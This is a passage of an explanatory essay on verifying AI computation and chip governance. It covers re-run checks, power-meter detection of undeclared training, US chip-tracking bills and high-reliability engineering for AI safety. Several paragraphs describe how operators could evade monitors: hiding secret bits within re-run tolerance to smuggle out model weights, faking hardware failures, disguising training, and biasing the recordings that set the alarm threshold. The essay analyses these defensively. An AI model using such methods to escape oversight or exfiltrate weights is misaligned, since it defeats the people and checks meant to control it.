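Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because GPUs can add numbers in different orders and round differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and produced 80 different answers. An inspector must therefore allow some difference, and a cheat can try to stay within that allowance.

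The method in *DiFR* keeps the allowance for rounding differences small. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then the program adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. An inspector who knows the seed, the number used to generate the noise, can repeat the choice. Suppose the inspector's two best tokens score 5.31 and 5.29, and the operator chose the lower one. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02, but not a gap of 3. In the paper's experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and the average gap over many tokens showed whether something was wrong.

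A provider might cut costs by storing a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. The method distinguished the 4-bit model from the proper one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the inspector had to accept results from different kinds of GPU. For one of the three models, this wider allowance hid a slight increase in temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the increase.

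A small allowance can still matter at a large scale. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of secret information in each token without failing a re-run. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Calculations that always give identical bits would prevent most of this leakage, and some AI developers already use them. An inspector who matched the operator's hardware and settings would then need no allowance.

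An honest operator with a defective GPU will sometimes fail a re-run, and a dishonest one can blame a defect that does not exist. Cankaya and colleagues considered an operator who fakes hardware failures to send a message through their timing. At the normal failure rate, a cluster of the size they considered could send only about 1,000 bits a day. An inspector with good statistics on the normal rate can also suspect cheating if failures are too frequent.

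### Looking for undeclared work

Re-running checks only the work that an operator declares. A power meter outside the operator's control could reveal the rest. During training, GPUs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which takes less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm. In simulated data centres, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody tried to hide.

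They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked, hiding it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the program still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, training this way needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing for the same result. Real data centres may be harder to monitor than simulated ones, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms.

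Earlier researchers trained programs to recognise the electrical signals of AI training with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent for some disguises the programs had not seen before. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used measurements from a real GPU and a program that instead learned what the permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. The program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

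The program depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. If the inspector leaves out a permitted activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever that activity occurs, so the inspector will notice. A dishonest operator can cause a much worse failure by secretly training during the recordings that set the alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of those recordings would exceed it. Once training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings, the threshold rose high enough to miss one kind of hidden training completely. The inspector would have had no warning, because there were no extra false alarms and a test with undisguised training still set off the alarm. The experiment used only one GPU and did not include an operator who adapted to the detector.

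Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that monitor data between chips, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer independently missed 30 per cent of violations, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would get past all six. They call the layers "largely independent", which seems a little optimistic. The data monitors and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, and a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach staff for interviews. None of the technical layers helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about, so the control scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) depends on gathering chips into monitored facilities.

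### Chip-security laws in the United States

American legislators have concentrated on the simpler problem of locating chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, aims to stop smuggling to China. Its original text would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would also make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

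One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away, because nothing travels faster than light. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. This distance limit holds against any adversary, as long as the reply comes from the chip and not from someone who has copied its secret key.

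The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. It has since announced that certain cloud providers outside the United States must use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This suggests tracking is feasible when the chip's owner cooperates, but not that it would withstand a determined smuggler.

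Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Act goes with two other measures: the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

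The Senate passed a separate bill in May 2026 that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. None of the reported provisions requires an off-switch or a check on what a chip computes.

### Reliable hardware and harmful models

A chip with a design proved correct, no defects and a valid licence will run a harmful AI model as correctly as a good one. Re-running the computation would only confirm that the harmful model gave the declared output. To make the model itself trustworthy, engineers would have to apply similar methods to its behaviour, and people disagree about whether this is possible.

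Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, and in 2022 called for a specification with hundreds of pages of required behaviours and acceptable errors. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* responds that high-reliability engineers begin by knowing exactly what their product should do in every situation that matters. Nobody could write this down for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud-computing business, because no such business existed.

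Such an AI has no known worst-case envelope and no formula for its safety margin. The essay still considers the engineers' other practices a bare minimum. They build models that predict how a product will behave, then compare those predictions with detailed measurements to find out what they have missed. This is how a team built instruments for the Parker Solar Probe that worked the first time they entered the sun's outer atmosphere. An AI that could spread around the world and entrench its power would also have to behave well the first time. The essay's author admits not knowing how to reach that level of understanding.

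Some readers replied that developers need only specify what an AI must not do. One cited Nancy Leveson, whose methods start from the accidents engineers want to prevent and the conditions that make them possible. Listing only prohibitions would shorten the specification, but the essay argues that a capable AI would find loopholes in any such list, and that nobody knows how to make it follow the intent behind the list.

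Another reader suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99 per cent success rate at one kind of job. The essay's author compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. The comparison is fair for an AI with broad freedom to act. It is a weaker objection to using AI for jobs where conditions stay close to those in testing, such as finding proofs that a separate program checks.

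A third suggestion was to use many AIs to check one another, as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. That works well only if the AIs misbehave independently. Copies of the same model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one will often mislead them all. Separately trained models should share fewer faults, but they learn from much of the same text, so they may still fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.
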